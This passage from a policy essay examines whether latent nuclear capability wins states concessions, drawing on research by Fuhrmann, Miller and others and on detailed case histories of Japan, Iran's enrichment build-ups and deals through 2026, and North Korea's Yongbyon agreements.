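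Japan had less nuclear equipment when it made its largest gain. Its first commercial power reactor started up in the mid-1960s, and the plant it planned for reprocessing used fuel, at Tokai, did not start until 1977. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato wanted the United States to assure Japan of nuclear protection and to return Okinawa, which it had governed since the Second World War, without American nuclear weapons there. President Johnson gave the assurance in 1965, and President Nixon agreed in 1969 to return the islands. Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in early 1970, and Okinawa came back under Japanese rule in 1972.

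A second bargain followed once the Tokai plant was ready to open. The Carter administration, which wanted to discourage reprocessing everywhere, objected to the plant and then accepted it with limits on its operation. This time the talks were about a plant Japan had already built, and Japan gained permission to use it.

The nuclear option was only one influence on the Okinawa decision. Japan and the United States could each leave their security treaty from 1970, and the American bases were unpopular with the islanders. Whitlark and Mehta go further and attribute significant American military and economic assistance after 1972 to Japan's open civilian nuclear program. That seems too strong, since Japan was already one of the world's largest economies and had been an American ally for two decades. Still, Japan recovered Okinawa years before it had a reprocessing plant of any size, which fits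 Spaniel's view that being able to build weapons can bring concessions without the expense of building them.

Allies also have advantages that an adversary cannot copy. As Volpe explained for the Carnegie Endowment (2018), an ally's bomb could draw its patron into a local war and restrict the patron's freedom of action, so the patron has its own reasons to make concessions. The United States was also not going to bomb its allies' nuclear sites, such as Karlsruhe in Germany or Tokai in Japan. Fuhrmann's *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026) names Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as particularly well placed to gain from latency, because few observers think any of them is trying to build a bomb. A government under sanctions and at odds with the United States lacks that trust, even if it has few centrifuges.

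### Sanctions and attacks

Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) finds that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the American threat of sanctions credible by writing it into law, the threat has deterred states from starting weapons programs, but sanctions have not halted programs already under way. The deterrence is easy to overlook. Suppose ten governments consider a weapons program and the threat of sanctions deters eight. The other two go ahead because they care least about sanctions, and sanctions then fail to stop them. A list of sanctions cases would include only those two failures.

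Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* reports that nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programs between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple did so afterwards, a fall from about one every two years to one every 17 or so. Most countries also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in those decades, which could explain much of the drop. Miller's better evidence for the effect of sanctions is that states were much more likely to abstain if they depended heavily on the United States, since a worldwide change like the treaty would not obviously have affected those states most. South Korea and Taiwan held back even after they had started programs. Julia MacDonald, in an ISSF roundtable on Miller's later book, found the case for sanctions convincing.

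These findings concern weapons programs, and a state that only wants leverage may never start one. Whitlark and Mehta, in preliminary work with two colleagues, found no clear effect of sanctions, military force or diplomacy on whether states give up latent capacity. This does not necessarily contradict their earlier conclusion that latency invites coercion, because a state may come under pressure and still keep its plants. It would then keep its bargaining chip but face pressure for many years. Miller (2019) adds that sanctions relief has to be prompt and meaningful if sanctions are to remain useful. Late or minor relief also reduces what a state can gain from a build-up.

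Attacks on nuclear facilities are rarer and do much more damage. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation prevented attacks. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways.

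A history of violent conflict between the two states was one predictor of attack, with an estimated coefficient of 2.845 (standard error 1.006). A later rerun with the original data and code produced the same numbers. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so past violence is clearly associated with a higher chance of attack, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons, mostly during wars already under way. Good Authority, a political science site, could once list only two peacetime strikes, Israel's on Iraq and on Syria, and noted that Israel and Iran had no history of direct war. Israel and Iran exchanged missile fire in 2024, and Israel attacked Iran's program the next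 year. That is roughly the order of events one would expect from Fuhrmann and Kreps's work.

The risk of attack varies so much between countries that an average would mislead almost any government that used it. In the worked example, building stopped being worthwhile once the chance of attack passed 15 percent. The chance that the United States would attack West Germany or Japan was far below any such threshold, while Israel has bombed the nuclear programs of three of its enemies.

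Bombing can also backfire on the attacker. According to the Belfer Center, Iraq intended its Osirak reactor to develop know-how rather than to produce plutonium for a bomb, and Israel's 1981 strike set off a far more determined weapons effort. Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted that effort. The risk of a similar outcome may not deter a rival from attacking, because Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states accept substantial harm to their own interests when they feel threatened enough.

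### Missing cases and hidden bargains

All these estimates rest on a small number of decisions. According to Sverre Lodgaard's review of Fuhrmann's book, 13 countries could produce only laboratory quantities of bomb material, ten could make enough for at least one bomb but built none, and another ten built weapons. Matching each country with several rivals adds many rows of data without adding governments that decided whether to build. Comparing early and late bargainers could settle Volpe's dispute with Bas and Coe, but there would be only a handful of states in each group.

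Those governments also chose when to build. A state may open a plant because its region is becoming more dangerous, or because it expects concessions from its rival. In either case, the plant did not cause the crises or concessions that followed. Fuhrmann observes that few states have ever made an all-out effort to build a bomb and then stopped, and that most apparent reversals were by governments that had been hedging all along. If so, the states that traded away their nuclear option were often the ones least attached to it, and we can learn little from their deals about what it would take to stop a more determined state.

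*Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser, 2026) argues that studies of nuclear-armed states have gone wrong by neglecting the choices made by the targets of threats. A government that expects to give in can avoid the crisis, so the confrontations that do occur involve unusually stubborn opponents, and threats look less effective than they are. The effect of latent capacity could be underestimated in the same way. If a patron offers troops or technology as soon as it notices an ally's reprocessing plant, the ally never has to make a demand, and a researcher looking for threats would miss the concession.

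Even when a government makes a demand, both sides have reasons to keep it quiet. An open threat to proliferate damages the government's diplomatic relations, and a patron that rewards one ally does not want others to make the same demand. Fuhrmann found a secret Brazilian document from 1978 stating that latency increased the country's political and economic bargaining power. This is good evidence of what Brazilian officials believed, but it does not show that anyone conceded anything. Failed attempts are probably even easier to miss, since a hint that the other side ignored leaves no agreement for historians to explain. Nobody knows whether more successes or failures are hidden, so the known cases could make the strategy look either better or worse than it is.

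The main statistical results also compare states that have the technology with states that do not. But a government preparing for talks often already has a plant and is deciding whether to enlarge it. Fuhrmann's estimate of 8 to 12 percent is for acquiring the technology, not for going from 1,000 centrifuges to 10,000.

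## Iran: one build-up that ended in a deal and one that ended in war

Iran has twice faced the choice of whether to enlarge a nuclear program it already had, which those statistics leave out. Between 2006 and 2013 it went from a single cascade, a group of linked centrifuges, to about 19,000 machines. The 2015 agreement let it keep about 5,000 of them enriching uranium. From 2019 it expanded the program again, this time to higher enrichment levels, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its plants while talks were still going on. The two episodes share a government, a main opponent and a negotiator, Abbas Araghchi, so they make a better comparison than most pairs of countries would.

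The table lists the size of Iran's program alongside the offers made at the time. The figures for June 2025 come from the September edition of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Stocks up to 2015 are given as the weight of uranium gas, and later stocks as the weight of the uranium in the gas, which is about a third less. The first two breakout times come from the formula given earlier, and the rest are estimates by officials or analysts.

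| Date | Centrifuges installed | Enriched uranium | Breakout time | Offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2005 | 164, idle | almost none | about 30 years | Europeans offer reactors, fuel and trade for no enrichment for at least ten years |
| October 2009 | about 8,700 | 1,800 kg below 5% | five to six months | Reactor fuel in return for 1,200 kg of the stock |
| November 2013 | about 19,000 | 7,200 kg up to 5%, 196 kg at 20% | two to three months | A freeze, then a final deal with limited enrichment |
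| July 2015 | 6,104 under the deal | at most 300 kg at 3.67% | one year | Sanctions relief |
| April 2021 | 7,000 to 8,000 | about 3,000 kg, nearly all up to 5% | about three months | Both sides return to the 2015 terms |
| November 2024 | roughly 17,500 | 182 kg at 60%, plus lower levels | a week or two | Iran offers to stop adding to its 60% stock |
| June 2025 | over 20,000 | 9,875 kg, including 441 kg at 60% | two or three days | United States demands an end to enrichment |
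| February 2026 | known plants in ruins | 60% stock unverified | unknown | Iran offers a pause of several years and dilution of the 60% stock |
| June 2026 | known plants in ruins | 60% stock unverified | unknown | Dilution inside Iran as a minimum, enrichment left for later talks |

### Ten years of building for 5,000 centrifuges

In October 2003, a year after an opposition group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment, and it stopped its only cascade of 164 centrifuges. The suspension did not at first cover the plant at Isfahan that turns uranium concentrate into gas. Hassan Rouhani, then the chief negotiator and later president, told colleagues that Iran had used the calm of the talks to finish that plant. His remark suggests that Iran was hedging, because a government building for leverage would not need calm. But Rouhani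 had a reason to exaggerate, since he was also defending himself against critics who thought he had conceded too much.

In the spring of 2005 Iran proposed to start with about 3,000 centrifuges, under constant inspection and with all the enriched uranium turned into reactor fuel. The Europeans did not accept. In August they offered help with power reactors, guaranteed fuel, trade and some security assurances if Iran gave up enrichment and reprocessing, with a review after ten years. Iran rejected the offer and restarted Isfahan within days. It restarted enrichment early in 2006, and by the end of that year the United Nations Security Council had imposed the first sanctions.

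The plant at Natanz then grew quickly, to about 3,000 centrifuges by late 2007 and 8,700 by late 2009. Iran expanded it openly, as a bargainer would be expected to. It was also secretly building a second plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom, and disclosed it only in September 2009, when Western governments were about to reveal it. Because Iran had hidden Fordow, the plant was more likely meant as a backup in case Natanz was bombed than as a bargaining chip, though it became a valuable one once it was public.

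A month later Iran received an offer that shows how a build-up can spoil a deal. A small reactor in Tehran, which makes medical isotopes, was running short of fuel enriched to 20 percent. The United States, Russia and France proposed that Iran send out 1,200 kilograms of its low-enriched uranium in exchange for finished fuel. That was two thirds of its stock, and the rest would have been too little for a bomb. Iran accepted in principle, backed away when politicians at home attacked the plan, and in February 2010 began enriching to 20 percent itself. In May Brazil and Turkey persuaded Iran to agree to send out the same 1,200 kilograms. By then it had about 2,400, so half would have stayed in the country, and it planned to keep enriching to 20 percent. Washington rejected the plan, and in June the Security Council passed its harshest sanctions on Iran yet. Seven months of production had made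 the same offer much less attractive to Washington, and the larger stock had won Iran no concessions.

The step to 20 percent is hard to classify. The uranium had a real civilian use, and Iranian leaders offered to stop producing it if someone sold them fuel. But enriching to 20 percent also completed most of the enrichment work remaining between reactor fuel and weapons-grade uranium. Iran's behavior two years later is more revealing. In September 2012 Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, told the United Nations that Iran must not collect enough 20 percent uranium for one bomb, which would take about 240 kilograms of gas. Iran kept producing it but converted part of it to oxide, which has to be turned back into gas before it can be enriched further. The stock of gas never reached the amount needed for a bomb. A government racing for a bomb would not have done this, but one that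 was hedging or bargaining would have good reason to stay just below the amount at which Israel had promised to act.

The interim agreement of November 2013 was a standstill, an agreed halt to expansion while talks continue. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent, diluted half of its uranium gas enriched to 20 percent, converted the other half to oxide and installed no more centrifuges. It received about $7 billion of sanctions relief over six months and a written promise that the final deal would include an enrichment program of an agreed size. The final talks took 20 months, but neither side's position got much worse, because the program did not grow in that time.

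Under the agreement of July 2015, Iran could run 5,060 simple centrifuges at Natanz for ten years. It kept another 1,044 at Fordow but could not use them to enrich uranium for 15 years. During those 15 years it also could not enrich uranium above 3.67 percent or hold more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. Iran dismantled about 13,000 centrifuges and shipped some 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, nearly all of it between October 2015 and January 2016. In those roughly three months it reversed most of a build-up that had taken seven years.

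The 5,060 centrifuges Iran kept running were a large gain over the European offer of 2005, which allowed none, but only about 2,000 more than Iran itself had asked to start with that year. Jacob Lew, the American treasury secretary, estimated in 2015 that sanctions had cost Iran more than $160 billion in oil revenue since 2012 alone, which is over $30 million for each of those centrifuges. A utility could have bought as much enrichment as all of them did in a year for less than half a million dollars on the world market. Iran obviously valued them for other reasons, such as national pride or a weapon option, and only its leaders could judge whether those reasons justified the cost.

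It is also unclear how much the build-up helped win the concession. American officials told Iran in secret talks in Oman in 2013 that they could accept some enrichment. One explanation is that Iran's 19,000 centrifuges had made a complete ban unrealistic. Another is that sanctions, which had more than halved Iran's oil exports, had made Iran willing to agree to a limit low enough for Washington to accept. Both are probably true. In the earlier model, sanctions were the American build-up, and the two build-ups should have cancelled out. Iran did better than that on enrichment, and its eventual deal was better than the one it had refused earlier, as Bas and Coe would predict. The deal came about nine years after Iran's first working cascade, well past the stage at which Volpe expects a state to bargain best.

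### Leverage, hedging or retaliation after 2018

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. For another year, the IAEA continued to confirm that Iran was keeping its commitments. Iran then abandoned them one by one, and each step has at least two plausible explanations.

| Step | What came shortly before | Could Iran undo it? | What fits best |
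|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 to January 2020: five breaches of the limits | A year of American sanctions | Yes, within months | Leverage |
| January 2021: 20% enrichment | Killing of a leading nuclear scientist | Yes | Retaliation, then leverage |
| April 2021: 60% enrichment | Sabotage at Natanz | Yes, apart from the skill gained | Retaliation, then leverage |
| June 2022: removal of IAEA cameras | Censure by the IAEA's board | No | Retaliation or hedging |
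| Mid-2023: slower 60% production | Quiet talks with Washington | Yes | Leverage |
| December 2024: Fordow's 60% output rises sevenfold | Another censure, and Trump's re-election | Yes | Leverage and retaliation |
| February to June 2025: rapid growth of the 60% stock | Talks under way from April | Yes, by dilution or export | Leverage or hedging |
| June 2025: announcement of a new plant | A finding that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations | Unknown | Retaliation, later hedging |

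The breaches of 2019 look most like bargaining. Iran spaced them about 60 days apart, announced them in advance, and said it would reverse them if it got the economic benefits it had been promised. *How Iran Overplayed its Hand*, an essay by the political scientist Smetana (2025), describes a calibrated approach, with enrichment slightly above the 3.67 percent limit and stocks slightly above theirs. Smetana argues that Iran had no other real leverage, because European efforts to keep trade going had brought it little relief. Iran dropped the last limit on centrifuge numbers in January 2020, in the same week as the next 60-day deadline. The step was therefore coming anyway, although it looked like revenge because an American drone had killed General Qassem Soleimani two days earlier.

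Retaliation better explains the timing of Iran's next steps. In November 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's earlier weapons work. According to Hickey, an arms-control analyst, parliament then ordered the government to accelerate the program, passing a law that Rouhani's government opposed. The law required enrichment to 20 percent and reduced inspections unless sanctions relief came within two months. The killing explains when parliament acted, but the law was also a conditional threat, made by legislators who would not have to negotiate. By November 2021, Hickey reports, Iran had produced 113 kilograms at 20 percent and installed equipment for making uranium metal.

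Iran first enriched uranium to 60 percent in April 2021, again in response to sabotage. SIPRI gave a technical reason to think that the quantity was unimportant to Iran at that stage. Iran fed the leftovers from 60 percent enrichment into another cascade to make 20 percent uranium, and it probably cut the 60 percent output so that the two stages would match.

Three years of these breaches did not improve the offer. Throughout the talks in Vienna, the proposal was roughly a return to the limits and sanctions relief of 2015. Negotiators came close to agreeing on it in March 2022 and again that August. Iran wanted a guarantee that no later president would withdraw from the deal as Trump had, and the Biden administration could not give one.

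Removing the cameras was the one step Iran could not reverse. The IAEA lost track of how many centrifuges, rotors and other parts Iran was making, and has reported that it cannot recover that knowledge. A bargainer should want to keep inspectors' records intact, because a promise to give up capacity is worth more when the other side can check how much there is. Iran may have acted in anger at the board's censure, but whatever its motive, the gap in the records helped it hedge and hurt the prospects for any later deal.

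The slowdown of 2023 is probably the best evidence that Iran was enriching uranium to gain leverage. While Iran and the United States negotiated a prisoner exchange and the transfer of $6 billion in frozen Iranian funds, Iran cut its production of uranium enriched to 60 percent from about 9 kilograms a month to about 3. Production returned to about 9 kilograms that autumn, when relations worsened after the war in Gaza began. Neither an effort to build a bomb nor a purely technical cause explains the decrease.

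### The rush before the strikes

In November 2024 Iran offered to stop adding to its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent if the IAEA's board refrained from censuring it, and the agency saw it begin preparing to stop. The board censured Iran anyway. Iran responded by announcing thousands of new centrifuges, and in December it raised planned output of 60 percent uranium at Fordow from 4.7 to 34 kilograms a month. That is about 47 grams an hour, compared with 5 in April 2021.

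In *Iran Ramps Up Nuclear Program Ahead of Trump's Return*, Davenport (2025) of the Arms Control Association interpreted this as an effort to gain leverage before Trump took office in January. Davenport also gave reasons Iran might want to keep open the option of building a bomb. Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's most powerful ally, and Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria had just fallen. Iranian politicians were openly debating whether the country needed a bomb. American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not building one but had put itself in a better position to do so.

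Iran achieved the higher output by feeding the two cascades involved with uranium already enriched to 20 percent instead of 5 percent, which left much less work to do. It added no centrifuges to them. The May edition of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) confirmed a rate of over 34 kilograms a month and listed what Fordow was consuming. The September edition shows that the 20 percent stock fell by 90 kilograms, to 184, in the four weeks before the strikes. At that rate, the stock would have run out in about eight weeks, so the higher output depended on uranium Iran had stored up earlier. A temporary increase suits a government with a deadline, but on 12 June Iran told inspectors that it planned to make more 20 percent uranium in another part of Fordow, which would have let it continue.

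Iran and the United States began talks in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent rose from 274.8 kilograms in February to 408.6 on 17 May. A bargainer would normally slow down when talks begin, as Iran had in 2013 and 2023. Smetana argues that Iran kept adding to its stock because it was short of time and wanted the Americans to feel the same urgency. The European parties to the 2015 agreement had until October 2025 to restore all the old United Nations sanctions through a procedure known as snapback. Smetana treats hedging as the secondary motive, since a larger stock would also help Iran if the talks collapsed.

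Davenport gives 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent as the amount needed for one bomb. Iran had enough for about four bombs in October 2024 and about ten by June 2025. The extra uranium barely changed the usual measure of the threat, the time Iran would need to produce the material for a first bomb, which was a matter of days at both dates. It did more to increase the number of bombs Iran could make before anyone stopped it. This made Iran look less like a country showing what it could do and more like one preparing an arsenal, which illustrates Volpe's trade-off.

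Smetana thinks Iran offered considerable restraint. It was apparently willing to return to the 2015 capacity limits, ship out its highly enriched uranium and accept intrusive inspections. Various sources support Iran's account that Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, provisionally agreed to low-level enrichment before the administration changed course and demanded that Iran stop enriching entirely. Smetana concludes that a deal in June would have been quite likely without that demand. This is hard to test because much of it rests on what Iran said it would accept, and a government that expects an attack has good reason to sound reasonable.

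Iran was losing credibility for another reason. On 9 June the head of the IAEA (2025) told its board that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites, and that the agency could not tell whether the material was still outside its control. Three days later the board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran announced the same day that it would set up a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors had arranged to visit on 13 June, but Israel attacked that morning, two days before the next round of talks.

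The strikes lasted until 24 June, and American bombers joined them on the 22nd. From satellite images, the IAEA judged that the strikes had destroyed or heavily damaged the enrichment halls at Natanz and done very significant damage to Fordow. Its last estimate was that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent on 13 June, and nobody outside the country has verified the amount since. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July. The Europeans offered to postpone snapback if Iran let inspectors in and resumed talks, but according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, they judged that Iran had not met their terms. The old sanctions returned through snapback in September 2025.

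### War and a short-lived agreement in 2026

Talks resumed in February 2026, when Iran had no known working enrichment plant. Davenport (2026), in *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*, pieced together the offer Iran made in Geneva on 26 February. Iran would stop enriching uranium for several years and dilute its 60 percent stock. It would later enrich to as much as 20 percent for research reactor fuel, using up to 30 cascades of advanced IR-6 centrifuges, and would not stockpile enriched gas.

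This was an ambitious opening position. Iran's full IR-6 cascades contain up to 174 centrifuges each, so 30 cascades would hold about 5,200, slightly more than the 5,060 centrifuges allowed to enrich uranium under the 2015 deal. If each did the work of five older ones, they could turn natural uranium into enough enriched uranium for a bomb in about ten weeks. The 2015 deal had aimed to make that take a year. Davenport agrees that the proposal was too loose to be a good barrier to a bomb, but regards it as a first bid and thinks Iran would have moved from it.

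The United States wanted Iran to give up all enrichment, dismantle its plants and allow its enriched uranium to be removed. The Omani mediator reported substantial progress, and the parties arranged to meet again on 2 March, but the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February. Trump said afterwards that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. The director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, testified in March that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since the previous summer. Davenport believes that Trump had probably decided on war before the last round ended, and that Witkoff had misunderstood basic facts about Iran's program and proposal.

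Iran responded with missiles and drones and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the world's oil and gas. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire on 8 April, and on 17 June the U.S. and Iranian presidents signed the memorandum reproduced in NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026). The United States agreed to lift its naval blockade within 30 days, immediately issue waivers for Iranian oil exports, and end all sanctions on a schedule to be set in a final deal. It also promised to work with regional partners on a reconstruction plan of at least $300 billion. Iran repeated that it would not acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to deal with its enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it on site under IAEA supervision. The two sides would discuss enrichment later.

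The memorandum also contained a standstill. Iran would keep its nuclear program as it was, and the United States would impose no new sanctions and send no more forces to the region. Under the 2013 freeze, inspectors had visited Iran's enrichment plants daily to check compliance. This time they had no access to the bombed sites, so they could not establish what condition the program was in when Iran promised to freeze it.

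Fighting resumed within two weeks, after the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships. Davenport (2026), in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, reports that the sides were still far apart. Trump had suggested he would accept a 15-year suspension of enrichment instead of a permanent ban, but Iran wanted a shorter suspension. Trump also seemed to want the diluted uranium sent abroad, while Iran wanted to keep it. The location matters because a country with centrifuges can enrich diluted uranium again. By Holdren's figures, uranium diluted to 5 percent retains 71 percent of the enrichment work already done.

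The 60 days for reaching a final deal ran out on 17 August, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). American and Iranian officials met for three hours in New York in September, but Iran denied that it had dropped its conditions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran holds to conditions after talks with US envoys*. In November Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran would not remove "a single atom" of its enriched material, and RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) adds that he had told Russia, the most likely destination for the material, the same thing. A few days later a foreign ministry spokesman ruled out suspending or reducing enrichment for the sake of a deal, according to Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its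 Nuclear Program Lately* (2026). As far as outsiders can tell, however, Iran may not be enriching uranium now.

The plant that Iran announced on the eve of the 2025 strikes is one reason for doubt. The IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*. Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while Trump is threatening to bomb its nuclear sites again, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. The two sides are stuck because the threat of bombing gives Iran more reason to hide the plant, and the United States has more reason to fear it while it stays hidden.

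At the start of December 2026, there was neither a final agreement nor a full-scale war. Araghchi said in Doha that Iran would return to talks and reopen the strait if the United States accepted seven demands, according to Geo News' *Tehran lays down conditions for US diplomacy* (2026). Iran has not published the list. Naharnet's *Iran insists no talks with US until 7 conditions are met* (2026) reports that, according to state media, it includes the release of Iranian money and an end to sanctions and the blockade. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has suggested letting Iran enrich a limited amount of uranium for civilian use in exchange for free passage through the strait.

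### Why the outcomes differed

The clearest difference between the two cases is what the United States demanded. In 2013 it accepted some enrichment, which Iran had insisted on since 2005, and a deal followed. In 2025 and early 2026 it demanded zero enrichment, and there was no deal. This change would also explain why the United States refused Iran's 2025 offer even though, by Smetana's account, it roughly matched the 2015 limits. But the new demand may partly reflect how weak Iran had become, since a president who expects bombing to succeed with few losses can ask for more.

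Israel was freer to attack in 2025 than in 2012. In 2012 it faced a large Hezbollah rocket force on its border, intact Iranian air defenses and an American president who opposed a strike. By 2025 Hezbollah was much weaker, Israeli aircraft had destroyed many of Iran's air defenses in October 2024, and Trump was willing to join in. Smetana believes that Israel would probably have attacked in 2024 if President Biden had not held it back. Israel still lacked bombs heavy enough for Fordow, so American participation also mattered.

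Sanctions explain less of the difference, since Iran faced severe sanctions in both episodes. In 2015, however, Iran could believe that limits on its program would bring lasting relief. After 2018 it knew that the next president, or the same one, could withdraw that relief. This lowered the value of any American offer and gave Iran a reason to keep capacity in reserve, which made its own promises less convincing.

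American demands and the ease of attacking Iran explain the attacks of June 2025 and February 2026 better than the size of Iran's build-up does, because both were present each time. The build-up is a plausible explanation for the first attack. Iran's stock of near-weapons-grade uranium had never grown so fast, and its breakout time had fallen from months to days. But by February 2026, Iran's known enrichment capacity was close to zero, far below its 2013 level. The surviving stock of 60 percent uranium was still a danger, but a build-up in progress cannot have been the reason for the second attack, because American intelligence saw none. The stated grounds for the second war also included other issues, such as Iran's missiles.

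### Effects of the build-up and events that only followed it

Iran's first build-up clearly caused the United Nations sanctions of 2006 to 2010, since the Security Council imposed them because Iran refused to stop enriching uranium. The build-up probably also helped Iran win the right to keep 5,060 centrifuges. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 while Iran was meeting its commitments, so a smaller program might not have prevented the withdrawal, and the second build-up could not have provoked it.

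The second build-up led to snapback, because the Europeans acted over Iran's breaches and its uranium stock. Its connection with the strikes is less direct. It is hard to imagine Israel bombing Natanz and Fordow if Iran had stayed within the 2015 limits, but the last rush to enrich uranium may not have been decisive. If Israel was ready to strike in 2024, it was ready when Iran had less than half of the uranium it would eventually enrich to 60 percent. The rush most likely made it easier to persuade Trump and to justify the attack in public. Smetana thinks Iran's mistake was to underestimate Israel's willingness to attack during negotiations.

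On paper, the terms of June 2026 were better for Iran than those of 2015, which had left the main American trade embargo in place and promised no reconstruction money. Iran won the 2026 terms after losing nearly all of its known enrichment capacity, mainly because it could keep the Strait of Hormuz closed. Closing the strait hurts importers every day, whereas a centrifuge only threatens future harm. Iran's uranium still gave it leverage that its centrifuges no longer could, because a few hundred kilograms of gas in small cylinders are much easier to move and hide than a plant with thousands of machines. Washington moved from demanding the uranium's removal to accepting its dilution inside Iran as a starting point. The missing cylinders are also the most likely nuclear reason for another attack.

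## North Korea: trading the same reactor more than once

North Korea makes its plutonium at Yongbyon, a complex north of Pyongyang that has never been bombed. Since 1994, North Korea has agreed or offered five times to freeze, disable or dismantle its facilities there. The complex developed around a reactor that generates only 5 megawatts of electricity, about half a percent of what a large power reactor supplies, but makes roughly enough plutonium for one bomb a year. A chapter from Brookings (2016) traces the reactor's design to declassified British blueprints. The reactor runs on natural uranium, so North Korea could fuel it without enrichment, and its used fuel is an ideal source of weapons plutonium.

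In several rounds North Korea asked for light-water reactors, the ordinary kind of power reactor, whose used fuel is much less convenient for bombs.

| Round | Capacity added beforehand | North Korea's main demand | Terms | What happened to the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Unloading of about 8,000 fuel rods | Light-water reactors and better relations with Washington | Two reactors and 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year | Eight-year freeze, then restart |
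| 2005 | Plutonium from those rods and from a second load | A light-water reactor | Energy aid, and a promise to discuss a reactor | Kept running; first nuclear test in 2006 |
| 2007 | The nuclear test | Energy aid and an end to financial sanctions | Up to 1 million tons of oil or equivalent aid | Partial disablement, then restart in 2009 |
| 2012 | A second test and a hall of 2,000 centrifuges | Food aid | 240,000 tons of food, never delivered | Hall doubled in size |
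| 2019 | Four more tests and missiles able to reach the United States | Relief from the main UN sanctions | None | Still running, with new plants beside it |

### The fuel rods of 1994

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. When IAEA inspectors arrived in 1992, their measurements suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. The Independent reported that Western intelligence agencies suspected it had enough for one or two crude bombs. Inspectors could have settled the question by measuring fuel rods from known positions in the reactor to check whether they were the original ones, as North Korea maintained. If they were, little plutonium could be missing.

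On 14 May 1994 technicians began unloading the reactor's fuel rods with no inspectors present. US Defense Secretary William Perry had warned that Washington would seek UN sanctions if they did so, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Defusing North Korea's Nuclear Threat*. The technicians worked so hastily that the IAEA could no longer establish the reactor's history. The rods also contained plutonium that could now be reprocessed, enough for five or six bombs by Leon Sigal's estimate in the Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis*.

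North Korea denied that it wanted the plutonium for bombs. In a statement that the IAEA circulated, it described the work as refueling and said it would store the rods under the agency's control. It left the rods in a cooling pond and did not reprocess them, as a country would if it meant to bargain with them. Destroying the evidence of the reactor's history is harder to explain as bargaining, unless North Korea's leaders thought that doubt about whether they had one or two hidden bombs was useful in itself.

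The United States first offered formal talks if the IAEA found that no fuel had gone missing. By June it was seeking sanctions, which North Korea had said it would treat as a declaration of war. President Clinton decided to send reinforcements to South Korea. Former president Jimmy Carter, then in Pyongyang, persuaded North Korea's founder, Kim Il Sung, to accept a freeze. The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework that October.

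North Korea stopped the reactor, closed the reprocessing plant and halted work on two larger reactors, of 50 and 200 megawatts. KEDO, the consortium that carried out the deal, lists all four among the frozen facilities. In return the United States promised two light-water reactors with a combined 2,000 megawatts by 2003, according to NTI, and a formal assurance against nuclear attack. Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework* describes the oil as compensation for the energy North Korea would forgo until the first new reactor was running. On paper the exchange was generous, since the new reactors would have supplied about eight times as much power as the three they replaced.

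Washington probably most wanted to stop the larger reactors, which could have raised North Korea's plutonium production about fiftyfold. North Korea never finished them, even after the 1994 deal collapsed. Much of the capacity it gave up in the deal therefore did not yet exist. This fits Spaniel's argument that the ability to build can bring concessions by itself, and the half-built reactors and emptied core made North Korea's ability credible.

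The agreement left the 8,000 rods in sealed cans at Yongbyon. The rods were to leave the country only as the first light-water reactor neared completion.

### The collapse of 2002 and the first bombs

By the autumn of 2002 KEDO had delivered about 3.5 million tons of oil but had only just poured the first concrete for reactors due in 2003. That October American officials accused North Korea of secretly building an enrichment plant. Intelligence analysts thought the plant was at least three years from operating and could eventually supply two or more bombs a year, according to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*. Washington considered the plant a breach of the 1994 agreement, and KEDO stopped the oil shipments in November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and then reprocessed the fuel rods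 it had unloaded nine years earlier.

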